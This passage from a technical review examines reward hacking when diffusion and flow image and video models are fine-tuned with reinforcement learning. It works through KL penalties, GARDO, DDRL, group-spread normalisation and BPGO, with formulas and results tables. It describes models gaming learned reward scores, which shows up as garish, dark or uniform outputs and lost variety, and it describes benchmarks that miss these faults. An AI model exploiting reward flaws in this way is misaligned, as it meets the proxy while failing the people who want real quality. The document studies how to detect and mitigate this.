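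To test the marking, Wang and colleagues drew 400 test points, 40 for each ability, and had five people judge each one. Gemini agreed with the majority of the five 83% of the time. The agreement among the annotators themselves was 0.92. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was 0.66:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. Gemini did best on style (accuracy 0.90, kappa 0.76) and worst on prompts that combine several concepts (0.79 and 0.58), but the figures for each ability are rough because they are based on 40 points each.

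So Gemini makes a mistake on about one point in six. How this affects a comparison between two models depends on the kind of mistake. If errors are equally common for passes and fails and for both models, they shrink the measured difference to about two thirds of its true size. The HPSv2 run's measured loss of 2.5 points would then mean a true loss of nearly 4. If Gemini is instead more lenient or stricter with oversaturated pictures, the comparison could be wrong in either direction. The human check doesn't settle which case applies, because it mixed pictures from models of different strengths and didn't compare Gemini's accuracy on hacked and normal pictures.

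The paper also inadvertently indicates how noisy the benchmark is. The untrained FLUX.1-dev scores 61.30 in one table and 60.97 in another, with differences of more than a point in some categories. A loss of 2.5 points is well outside that range, but the 0.5-point gain from training on HPSv2 and CLIP could be noise.

UniGenBench doesn't detect two of the problems described here. Its test points cover the content and style that the prompt requests, so an unnaturally dark image loses no points unless the prompt rules out that darkness, as the UnifiedReward run shows. Gemini also scores each of the four images per prompt separately, so four identical images can get full marks.

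### What a convincing test would include

In a convincing test, people would compare pictures from the base model and the trained model for the same prompt, without knowing which is which. They should judge realism and fidelity to the prompt separately, since the runs on HPS suggest that a picture can become more appealing while losing both. The test should also cover several stages of training, because a single comparison at step 100 could show an improvement in a run that collapses at step 160.

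The number of comparisons matters too. With 240 prompts and one judgement each, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so a true preference of 55 to 45 could easily go undetected. Detecting it reliably takes around 800 judgements. Large preferences can be detected with far fewer, and Xue and colleagues' sample is adequate for those.

Evaluations should pair human comparisons with a measure of diversity across seeds, and preferably across prompts as well. Raters who see one pair of pictures at a time have the same limitation as a reward model, since they may prefer the trained model's picture in every pair without discovering that its pictures are all alike. Of the papers discussed here, Chen and colleagues' comes closest to a full test because it reports human evaluations alongside DivGenBench.

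The evaluation prompts should also come from a different source than the training prompts. Wang and colleagues kept the 600 UniGenBench prompts separate from their 5,000 training prompts, but the same Gemini pipeline wrote both. GenEval and T2I-CompBench are more independent, but they mainly test objects and their attributes rather than mood or finish. Very plain prompts are also useful. A prompt for a photo of a cup doesn't call for drama, gloss or darkness, so if they appear anyway, training is the most likely cause.

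## Does a penalty for leaving the base model prevent it?

Because the usual metrics can miss hacking, developers also use a KL penalty to limit how far the model moves from the base model, regardless of the reward. On SD3.5-M, the penalty prevents most of the measurable damage but slows training. Its formula helps explain both effects and shows which kinds of hacking remain possible.

### What the penalty charges for

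The penalty is a weighted squared difference between the velocities of the trained model and the base model. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the weight is about $1.6\,\Delta t\,(1-t)/t$. The same change in velocity therefore adds 81 times as much to the penalty at $t=0.1$, when fine texture forms, as at $t=0.9$, when the layout forms.

The squared difference measures the size of a change but not its direction. The penalty is the same for adding a missing fifth cat as for adding gloss if both change the velocity by the same amount. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore argues that limiting drift is not enough. It uses classifier-free guidance (CFG), a sampling technique that exaggerates the difference between a model's predictions with and without the prompt. On the image generator Z-Image, guidance raises the GenEval score from 0.258 to 0.667 with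 no further training. The paper proposes preserving the part of each update that aligns with the direction in which guidance moves the prediction.

The penalty also can't correct the reward's ranking of pictures. If training fully maximised expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, it would produce each picture with probability

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x)/\beta\big).$$

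Suppose the base model is equally likely to draw two pictures, and the reward overrates one of them by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.04$, the trained model would draw the overrated picture about twelve times as often as the other. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, so the real factor would differ. The penalty is strong against pictures that the base model almost never makes, whether they are bad, such as pure noise, or good. It is weak against a glossy finish that the base model already produces readily.

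A model can also lose much of its variety while its KL divergence from the base model stays small. If it keeps only a fraction $f$ of the base model's outputs, in their original proportions, the divergence is $\ln(1/f)$, which is only 2.3 when nine tenths of the outputs are lost.

The penalty is stricter than it needs to be in one respect. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that it compares the paths models take to generate pictures, whereas developers care about the finished pictures. A trained model that produces the same distribution of pictures as the base model is still penalized if it takes different paths. A small divergence between paths does guarantee similar outputs, because it is an upper bound on the divergence between outputs.

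### SD3.5-M with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on three rewards, each with and without the penalty. They set $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore. The training scores below come from each task's test prompts, and the other five scores come from DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Training score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
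|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
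| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, GenEval training lowers all five outside scores. PickScore falls by 1.18, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 76 to 24 for the base model's pictures. Text training has a similar but milder effect. With the penalty, both models improve on their task almost exactly as much as they do without it, while three of the five outside scores end above the base model's and the other two slightly below.

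When PickScore is the reward, the outside scores rise with or without the penalty. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because PickScore overlaps with those metrics. But without the penalty, the outputs converge on one style, and different seeds give nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevents this even at $\beta = 0.01$, although a weight that small penalizes lost variety only lightly. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, with no diversity score.

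Liu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "very little reward hacking occurred". The table supports this conclusion for average quality with the penalty on. Results on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the T2I-CompBench benchmark, also support it. The objects and relations in T2I-CompBench++ differ considerably from those in the training prompts, yet the GenEval-trained model's score rises from 0.285 to 0.545 for two-dimensional spatial relations and from 0.593 to 0.675 for counting. A model that had only learned to exploit errors in GenEval's object detector would be unlikely to make these gains.

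The claim is less secure for individual prompts. Liu and colleagues list among the paper's limitations that the penalty requires longer training and that "occasional reward hacking occurs for certain prompts", without saying how often. The small drop in average DeQA score, from 4.07 to 4.01, could mean a trivial loss on every prompt or the loss of a full point on 6% of them. DeQA is also designed to detect distortion and damaged texture, and in Hong and colleagues' test it did little better than chance at spotting faults such as doubled limbs. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings that could reveal the faults DeQA misses.

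### Is the penalty just a slow way of stopping early?

Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty does more than slow the run down. In their learning curves, the penalised runs eventually reach the high rewards of the unpenalised ones while preserving image quality. If the penalty only slowed the run down, stopping an unpenalised run sooner would give the same result with less computation.

The GenEval rows support the claim that the penalty does more than slow the model along the same route. If it only slowed the model, runs with and without the penalty should show the same damage at the same GenEval score. At 0.95, however, the penalised model has a DeQA score of 4.01 and the unpenalised model has 2.77. This evidence is limited because 0.95 is close to the maximum. A run can stay at that score while its pictures keep getting worse, and the table doesn't show how long the unpenalised run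 had been there. A stricter test would evaluate the unpenalised model when it first reached 0.95.

He and colleagues trained SD3.5-M using GRPO without a penalty and GRPO with a selective penalty, for 2,000 steps each. The score from HPSv3, a newer model in the HPS family, was 6.73 without the penalty and 8.61 with it. Slower training can't explain this difference, because both runs reached 0.95 on GenEval at a similar speed.

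A fixed penalty can still fail in a long run. He and colleagues also tested DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that trains the velocity directly and doesn't need step probabilities. With the penalty on throughout at $\beta = 0.04$, training from step 400 to step 1,200 raised the GenEval reward from 0.72 to 0.90, but image quality fell, with HPSv3 dropping from 11.51 to 10.04 and PickScore from 22.54 to 21.96.

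### Why DanceGRPO's developers saw no difference

Xue and colleagues dropped the penalty because they found "minimal performance differences". This finding seems to contradict the large gaps in Liu and colleagues' GenEval runs.

The choice of reward can explain much of the disagreement. Xue and colleagues mainly used learned rewards that score the whole picture or clip, such as HPS-v2.1 and VideoAlign. Liu and colleagues' closest match is their PickScore run, where the penalty barely changes the outside scores either. The penalty makes a much bigger difference with the GenEval and text-rendering rewards, which check only part of the picture.

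If "performance" means average scores for single pictures, it doesn't capture the loss of variety that Liu and colleagues found on PickScore without the penalty. Xue and colleagues did observe that different seeds gave more similar pictures after training.

Training length may also contribute, but it is hard to compare across the papers because their steps differ in batch size and number of updates. Short runs can't be the whole explanation, since GenEval fell in Xue and colleagues' own FLUX.1-dev run on HPS-v2.1 alone, so there was damage for a penalty to prevent. They addressed it by adding CLIP as a second reward. They also gave each group shared starting noise, which may have partly substituted for a penalty. *GRPO-Guard* offers another substitute, a repaired form of clipping. Xue and colleagues' observation is therefore a reason to doubt that the penalty affects preference scores much,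 but not a reason to think it unnecessary for fidelity or variety.

### Charging only for suspect pictures

A uniform penalty also slows useful learning. He et al. trained SD3.5-M to draw between one and nine objects. After 2,000 steps, the model trained with a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$ drew the correct number 41% of the time, compared with 77% for the model trained without one. On prompts for ten objects, the base model was correct 1% of the time, the model trained with the penalty 9%, and the model trained without it 28%.

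Their method, GARDO, applies the penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. For each picture it calculates

$$U_i = w_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w_{\text{Aesthetic}}(x_i) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x_i)\big],$$

where $w(x_i)$ is the share of other pictures in the batch that score lower than picture $i$. A picture that beats 95% of the others on legible text, but only 20% on Aesthetic and 30% on ImageReward, gets 0.70. The loss to minimise is then

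$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\mathcal{L}^{\,i}_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\mathbb{1}(U_i > u)\,D^{\,i}_{\text{KL}}\Big].$$

The threshold $u$ initially selects the most suspect 10% of pictures. That share grows by a tenth when average uncertainty rises above its recent maximum and shrinks by a tenth when average uncertainty falls below its recent minimum.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one when the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 steps at most. It multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the image network DINOv3, so a good picture that nearly duplicates another gets little credit.

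All the runs below started from SD3.5-M. The GenEval runs lasted 2,000 steps and the text runs 600.

| Training reward | Method | Training score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | base model | – | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval | no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval | penalty on all pictures, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO without diversity bonus | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
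| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| Text rendering | no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text rendering | penalty on all pictures, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text rendering | GARDO without diversity bonus | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Text rendering | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

(The runs with a penalty on all pictures also omit the division by the group's standard deviation. On GenEval, omitting it without adding a penalty raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.)

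GARDO gets nearly all of the unpenalised run's reward with much less damage, and it also does better on the counting task, scoring 77% for one to nine objects and 38% for ten. But its GenEval model still scores below the base model on HPSv3 and slightly below it on PickScore. The uniform penalty has the best quality scores and the lowest training scores. The table mainly shows a gain in speed, because it doesn't include a uniformly penalised run trained long enough to reach 0.95. In the DiffusionNFT experiment, which comes closer to that comparison, GARDO reached 0.95 in 400 steps with an HPSv3 score of 12.17. Both scores were higher than the uniform penalty's after 1,200 steps.

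Some of GARDO's other results are not fully independent of its training. He and colleagues count Aesthetic and ImageReward among the "unseen" metrics, although both help decide which images to penalise. They also measure diversity with DINOv3, which supplies the diversity bonus, so the rise to 24.95 is partly a gain on a proxy used in training. In the DiffusionNFT experiment, GARDO's diversity was 14.57, far below the base model's 21.84.

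Replacing the reference model is the riskiest of the changes. It lets training continue after a fixed reference would have halted it, but the penalty then no longer limits the total distance from the base model. The penalty grows with the square of the change in velocity, so twenty replacements, each made after an equal move in the same direction, would leave the model at about 400 times the divergence recorded before any single replacement. GARDO would then depend on its auxiliary reward models to detect a slow drift, because each new reference already includes the earlier drift. GARDO tests selective penalties and replacement only in combination, so its tables don't show how much each contributes.

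### Keeping the base model as the reference

Other designs keep a fixed reference model or adjust the penalty's strength. In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues adjust the strength automatically during training, because a fixed strength either limits reward gains or risks hacking.

Passaro and colleagues keep the original base model as the reference throughout and add a term for the finished pictures. In their main version, each picture earns a bonus

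$$b(x) \propto \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\|x-x'\|^{b_0} - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\|x-y\|^{b_0}, \qquad 0<b_0<2,$$

which is high when the picture's latent is far from those of the trained model's other pictures and close to those of the base model's. The bonus is simply added to the picture's advantage. Unlike a distance between velocities, it directly rewards the variety that the base model had.

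They tested the bonus on SD3.5-M with RAM, a faster method than GRPO that trains a model on its own pictures and weights each picture by its advantage. The model reached 0.95 on GenEval with 9% more diversity than RAM with a velocity penalty, and training took 7% longer. A version that directly rewards DreamSim diversity gained 17% in diversity on text rendering, but the 9% gain is more convincing because DreamSim is also the measure of diversity.

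### Anchoring the model to data

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that the usual penalty compares the models at the wrong latents. It evaluates both velocities at latents reached by the model being trained. Once the reward has pushed those latents into regions where the base model had little training, the base model's velocity is unreliable.

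To support their explanation, they trained the video model Cosmos2.5 with a very large penalty, $\beta = 0.1$. The KL divergence levelled off about halfway through the run, but later videos still developed noise textures. This shows that a stable divergence doesn't guarantee stable quality. The result is weaker evidence for their explanation, because a stable divergence may still be large. Even if the base model's velocities are perfectly reliable, a model with a total divergence of 10 can specialise in outputs that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 attempts.

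Their alternative, DDRL, replaces the comparison of velocities with ordinary supervised training on stored videos. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\lambda\!\left(\frac{R-Z}{\beta}\right)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta), \qquad \lambda(u) = -e^{-u},$$

where $Z$ plays the part of an average reward and $\tilde p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of stored videos with noise added. The KL divergence is now the other way round, with the data first, and minimising it amounts to minimising the usual denoising loss. In practice, each update uses

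$$\mathcal{L} = \|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2 - A\,\log \pi_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c),$$

where $\tilde x_t$ is a noised stored video, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise and $A$ is the group advantage divided by $\beta$. The stored videos can be real or come from the base model, and training needs no copy of the base model in memory.

Ye and colleagues prove that the full objective leads to the data distribution weighted by $\exp(R/\beta)$, the same form as under the usual penalty. The practical loss omits $\lambda$, so the proof doesn't cover it exactly. Because the divergence is reversed, the supervised term strongly discourages forgetting what the data contain but discourages additional bad outputs only indirectly. For example, a model that matches the data distribution in half its outputs and produces hacked videos in the other half incurs a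 divergence of only $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

The main experiments use versions of Cosmos2.5 with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. People compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced them. The vote figures below are for the smaller model with VideoAlign as the reward. Each is a method's share of wins minus DDRL's, in percentage points.

| Method | Text-to-video reward | Votes | Image-to-video reward | Votes |
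|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.079 | −4.2 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.254 | −6.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.069 | −13.0 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 0 | 0.177 | 0 |

DDRL won all 24 comparisons across both model sizes, two rewards and two tasks. In five of the eight settings, DanceGRPO earned a higher reward than DDRL but fewer votes, as one would expect from reward hacking. Most margins are small, but the consistent direction is more persuasive than any single result. If ten thousand votes were split evenly among the 24 comparisons, each would get about 400, with a margin of error of seven to ten points depending on the number of ties.

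In seven of the eight settings, DanceGRPO lost the vote to DDRL by a smaller margin than the base model did, which suggests that DanceGRPO's training often helped. Yet Ye and colleagues report that people consistently preferred the base model's videos to those from DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. Different checkpoints or prompts might explain the discrepancy.

It is also unclear how much of DDRL's advantage comes from the supervised half of its loss. NVIDIA's project page describes a DDRL run that skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The run reached rewards comparable to those of the two-stage version, with a denoising loss of 0.119 against 0.121. The supervised term can evidently replace a separate fine-tuning stage, so the natural control is a model that continues supervised training on the same videos without a reward.

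## Does dividing by the group's spread cause the hacking?

A KL penalty limits how far a model drifts, but it doesn't explain what drives the drift. Wang and colleagues, whose FLUX.1-dev runs turned garish under HPSv2 and dark under UnifiedReward, blame the division by the group's standard deviation. They call the problem an "illusory advantage". Their argument has four steps:

1. Pointwise reward models give nearly equal scores to similar pictures of the same prompt.
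2. The group's standard deviation, $\sigma_r$, is therefore small.
3. GRPO divides by $\sigma_r$, so the gradient carries a factor of $1/\sigma_r$.
4. Small errors in the scores, whether random noise or a consistent bias, therefore become large advantages, and the model over-optimizes for them.

The third step is simple algebra. Write $\Delta_i = R_i - \bar R$ for a picture's reward minus the group mean, so that its advantage is $\Delta_i/\sigma_r$. Every picture in the group has the same $\sigma_r$. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient is then

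$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \nabla_\theta\, r_{i,t}(\theta)\,\Delta_i\right].$$

Two groups of four pictures show the effect:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the tight group | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.303 | 0.306 |
| Scores in the wide group | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
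| Advantages in both groups | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | +1.60 |

Both groups get the same advantages, even though the second group's scores are spread 50 times as widely. The last picture in the second group may well be much better than the others, while the order in the first group could be due to noise in the scores.

### What the division changes

As a group's scores converge, $\Delta_i$ shrinks along with $\sigma_r$, so dividing by $\sigma_r$ does not make updates grow without limit. The squares of a group's advantages always average 1, and no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 2.6 for Wang and colleagues' groups of eight. A group with closely spaced scores therefore produces updates about as large as those from a group with widely spaced scores.

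The division also preserves the ranking and the relative gaps within a group. It only changes how much each prompt counts in the batch. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this weighting formally and shows that the expected advantage under GRPO is a biased estimate of the true one, because each contribution is multiplied by $1/(\sigma+\epsilon)$, where $\sigma$ is the expected spread of the scores and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

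The extra weight is harmful only if small score gaps are less reliable than large ones. If a reward model scores portraits within a narrow range but still ranks them correctly, dividing by the spread usefully compensates for that. But if the scores are close because the model can't reliably distinguish the pictures, dividing by the spread amplifies errors.

Dividing by the group's spread also weakens the KL penalty for tight groups, whose scores may be the least informative. For a given prompt, maximising $\Delta/\sigma_r - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$ is equivalent to maximising $\Delta - \beta\sigma_r D_{\text{KL}}$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty's strength relative to the raw score is about 0.0037 in the wide group and 0.00007 in the tight one.

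### Noise and bias have different effects

If the errors are random and unrelated to anything visible in the pictures, each update pushes the model in a random direction, and the pushes mostly cancel. After 160 steps, random pushes of size 1 leave the model about 13 units from its starting point, while a consistent push of 0.1 per step moves it 16 units. Random errors also can't explain why the reward keeps rising, because the next batch of pictures gets new errors.

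A consistent bias behaves differently. Take four pictures of equal quality and a reward model that adds a bonus $\lambda f_i$ for colour saturation. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(f_i-\bar f)}{\lambda\,\text{std}(f)} = \frac{f_i-\bar f}{\text{std}(f)}, \qquad \lambda>0.$$

The strength of the bias, $\lambda$, cancels out, so a very slight bias towards saturation produces the same advantages as a strong one. This could explain why pictures improve at first and get worse later. Early in training, large differences in quality can outweigh the bias. Once most pictures in a group are about equally good, the bias accounts for more of the remaining differences, and the division scales those differences back up to full size.

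Wang and colleagues' argument covers bias as well as noise. They also acknowledge that shrinking or clipping the advantages would slow the model's learning but wouldn't stop it from optimizing for unreliable gains in score. By their account, then, dividing by the group's spread makes a flaw in the reward more damaging but doesn't create it.

*NormGuard* finds that reinforcement learning consistently increases the size of a flow model's predicted velocity, and it links this increase to excess brightness and colour energy in the picture. The reward may not directly cause the increase, because scaling the velocity uniformly had no stable effect on reward in the paper's measurements. Random errors might contribute, since adding a random vector to another vector in many dimensions usually makes it longer. Amplified noise could then push pictures towards excess colour even without a bias in the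 reward. This is a conjecture, and it wouldn't explain why one reward leads to garish pictures and another to dark ones.

### Does hacking follow tight scores?

Wang and colleagues note that HPSv2 gives a smaller spread within groups than UnifiedReward and that the HPSv2 run collapsed earlier. This fits their argument, but it compares only two rewards, which also differ in architecture and training data. A smaller raw spread also isn't meaningful by itself, because multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would make the spread ten times as wide without changing any advantage. The spread matters relative to the reward model's errors, which the comparison doesn't measure.

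Tightly clustered preference scores may speed up hacking, but hacking also occurs when scores differ clearly. In Liu and colleagues' runs, training on GenEval without a KL penalty badly damaged picture quality, even though GenEval's counting reward clearly separates miscounted pictures from correct ones.

### Flow-GRPO's code may use a different denominator

The argument assumes that GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, as the published formula does. According to Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, Flow-GRPO's implementation subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch:

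$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(\text{all rewards in the batch}) + 10^{-4}} .$$

Suppose the batch-wide standard deviation is 0.02. The two example groups then get very different advantages:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight group | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Wide group | −5.0 | −2.5 | 0 | +7.5 |

The tight group now has little influence, and the wide group pushes 50 times as hard. For groups of equal size, the batch-wide denominator follows

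$$\sigma_{\text{batch}}^2 = \text{average of } \sigma_r^2 + \text{variance of the group means},$$

so differences between prompts keep it large even if every group is tight. A batch-wide denominator has a weakness of its own, which is that a few wide groups can dominate the update. If the last picture in the wide group scored 0.45 because of a flaw in the reward, that flaw now has far more influence than it would under group-wide division. A cap on the size of advantages limits this.

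A factor shared by the whole batch also has less effect than the formula implies. Lee and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor mostly cancels. A batch-wide denominator therefore matters mainly because it changes the relative weight of different groups.

It therefore matters which denominator Wang and colleagues used. They write the group-wide formula but say their baselines were trained with Flow-GRPO, and their training details don't specify the denominator in the code. If it was batch-wide, the HPSv2 and UnifiedReward runs went wrong even though the proposed mechanism was absent. If it was group-wide, the runs fit the argument but don't show that the division was the cause. The shared starting noise they used probably also made the images more alike and their scores closer together.

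Lee and colleagues tested a biased reward with a batch-wide denominator. The reward was how accurately SD3.5-M could remove noise from its own pictures. Among pairs of pictures for the same prompt, the more correct picture received the higher reward in 48% of pairs on GenEval and 51% on text rendering, so the reward was no better than chance at measuring correctness. But it strongly favoured simple pictures. Its correlation with visual complexity, estimated from file size, was about −0.75.

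Training on this reward made the pictures drift steadily towards one look. Their files were on average 36% smaller than the base model's on GenEval prompts and 46% smaller on text prompts. The GenEval score fell from 0.687 to 0.474 and the text score from 0.626 to 0.446, despite a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$. So this drift can happen without dividing by the group's spread. But the outcome depends on details of training, because a public model trained on the same reward with matching reported settings shows no such collapse.

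### Removing or replacing the division

He and colleagues tested removal directly by comparing their unpenalised SD3.5-M runs with versions that omit the standard deviation.

| | Base model | Text, with division | Text, without | GenEval, with division | GenEval, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training score | – | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.88 | 4.80 | 4.91 |
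| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 22.05 | 21.92 | 22.06 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 8.32 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 19.37 | 15.60 | 15.91 |

Removing the division improves all five outside measures in both runs, but all five remain below the base model's level. The change recovers about 40% of the lost PickScore on text rendering, but only 6% of the lost HPSv3 score and 5% of the lost diversity on GenEval. He et al. conclude that it helps but is not enough on its own.

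The test is somewhat indirect because both rewards are rule-based, while the illusory-advantage argument is mainly about learned preference scores that cluster together. Some of the improvement could also come from less optimisation, since training scores were slightly lower. If the baseline inherited Flow-GRPO's batch-wide denominator, the experiment removed a factor that all groups shared, which would reveal little about groups whose scores are close together.

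Sun and colleagues tested learned preference scores. They trained FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion v1.4 on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP, using DanceGRPO as the baseline. Their method first exaggerates large gaps,

$$\tilde A_i = \text{sign}(\Delta_i)\,|\Delta_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0,$$

and then normalises by the standard deviation across the batch. With $\gamma = 1$, for example, the wide group's advantages would be 2,500 times the tight group's, compared with 50 times under batch-wide division alone.

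| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.66 | 61.08 | 69.22 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.64 | 65.72 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.67 | 62.60 | 68.32 |

(UniGenBench++ is a later version of UniGenBench.) The method prevents the large drop on GenEval and reduces the drop on long prompts. The style score on short prompts still falls from 86.2 to 82.3, compared with a fall to 76.3 under DanceGRPO.

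These results are the best support here for changing the denominator, but the new method changes the shape of DanceGRPO's advantages as well. The DanceGRPO baseline also reached only 0.54 on GenEval, well below the 0.687 from Xue and colleagues' own FLUX.1-dev run on the same two rewards. That gap is larger than the improvement from the new method. Sun and colleagues used a public set of training prompts instead of Xue and colleagues' curated one, so the choice of prompts may matter as much as the normalisation.

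Sun and colleagues also assume that large advantages are safer to learn from. The selective penalty from He and colleagues is based on nearly the opposite concern, because it targets images that rank much higher on the training reward than on other reward models. A large advantage is unlikely to be random noise, but a strong reward bonus for glossy images could produce one just as easily as a real improvement could.

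Some form of scaling is still useful. *Reward Score Matching* notes that dividing by a scale term makes updates more comparable across reward functions. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) reports that training the video model Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B on raw rewards collapsed within about 250 steps, while training with group-wide standardisation converged. But the raw-reward version also didn't subtract the group mean, and the algorithm was FlowAWR, not GRPO, so the collapse doesn't show that the division itself was necessary.

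Removing the division may also leave one reward without any effect when an image run combines several, though the evidence comes from a language model and might not carry over to image models. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Removing the division lowered the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to zero, while average accuracy hardly changed, going from 30.2% to 29.3%.

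### Trusting some groups more than others

Other methods adjust a group's influence more directly. Liu, He and Li describe two that take opposite approaches to groups with similar rewards. SuperFlow treats these groups as uninformative, so it generates fewer pictures for their prompts and more for prompts with widely spread rewards, mainly to save computation. VGPO adds a term based on the absolute reward to keep the learning signal from vanishing in these groups.

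Bayesian Prior-Guided Optimization (BPGO), which Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning What to Trust*, judges a group by its average reward instead of its spread. It multiplies the group's loss by

$$w = 1 + \alpha\left[\frac{2}{1+e^{-k(\bar R - R_{\text{prior}})}} - 1\right],$$

where $R_{\text{prior}}$ is the reward one would expect. For images, this is the running average of earlier groups' rewards. The constant $k$ sets how sharply the weight changes, and $\alpha$ sets its range. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the best value in a text-to-video test, weights lie between 0.5 and 1.5. A group that scores above expectation counts for more, which is risky if its high score comes from hacking.

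BPGO also adds a second GRPO loss based on transformed rewards:

$$\tilde R_i = \big[\lambda(R_i-R_{\text{prior}}) + \mathbb{1}(R_i>R_{\text{prior}})\big]\,e^{R_i}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a contrast setting, and the indicator adds 1 for any picture whose reward is above the expected value. Liu, Liang and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2 for 200 steps and tested the two parts separately.

| Method | HPSv2 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
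|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2398 | 0.2270 | 1.148 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.2564 | 0.2242 | 1.061 |
| Group weights only | 0.2578 | 0.2244 | 1.079 |
| Transformed rewards only | 0.2562 | 0.2273 | 1.238 |
| Both | 0.2434 | 0.2288 | 1.214 |

The DanceGRPO run shows the usual sign of hacking, with a higher training reward and lower outside scores. Weighting groups barely changes this. Transforming the rewards keeps almost all of the HPSv2 gain and lifts both outside scores above the base model's. The combined method has good outside scores too, but it loses nearly four fifths of the HPSv2 gain, so part of its benefit may come from changing the model less.

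The group weights helped more in image-to-video generation with Wan2.2. Training with DanceGRPO lowered even the reward it was optimizing, from 2.67 to 2.07, which is a training breakdown rather than reward hacking. With group weights alone, the reward stayed at 2.67, but transformed rewards alone didn't prevent the breakdown.

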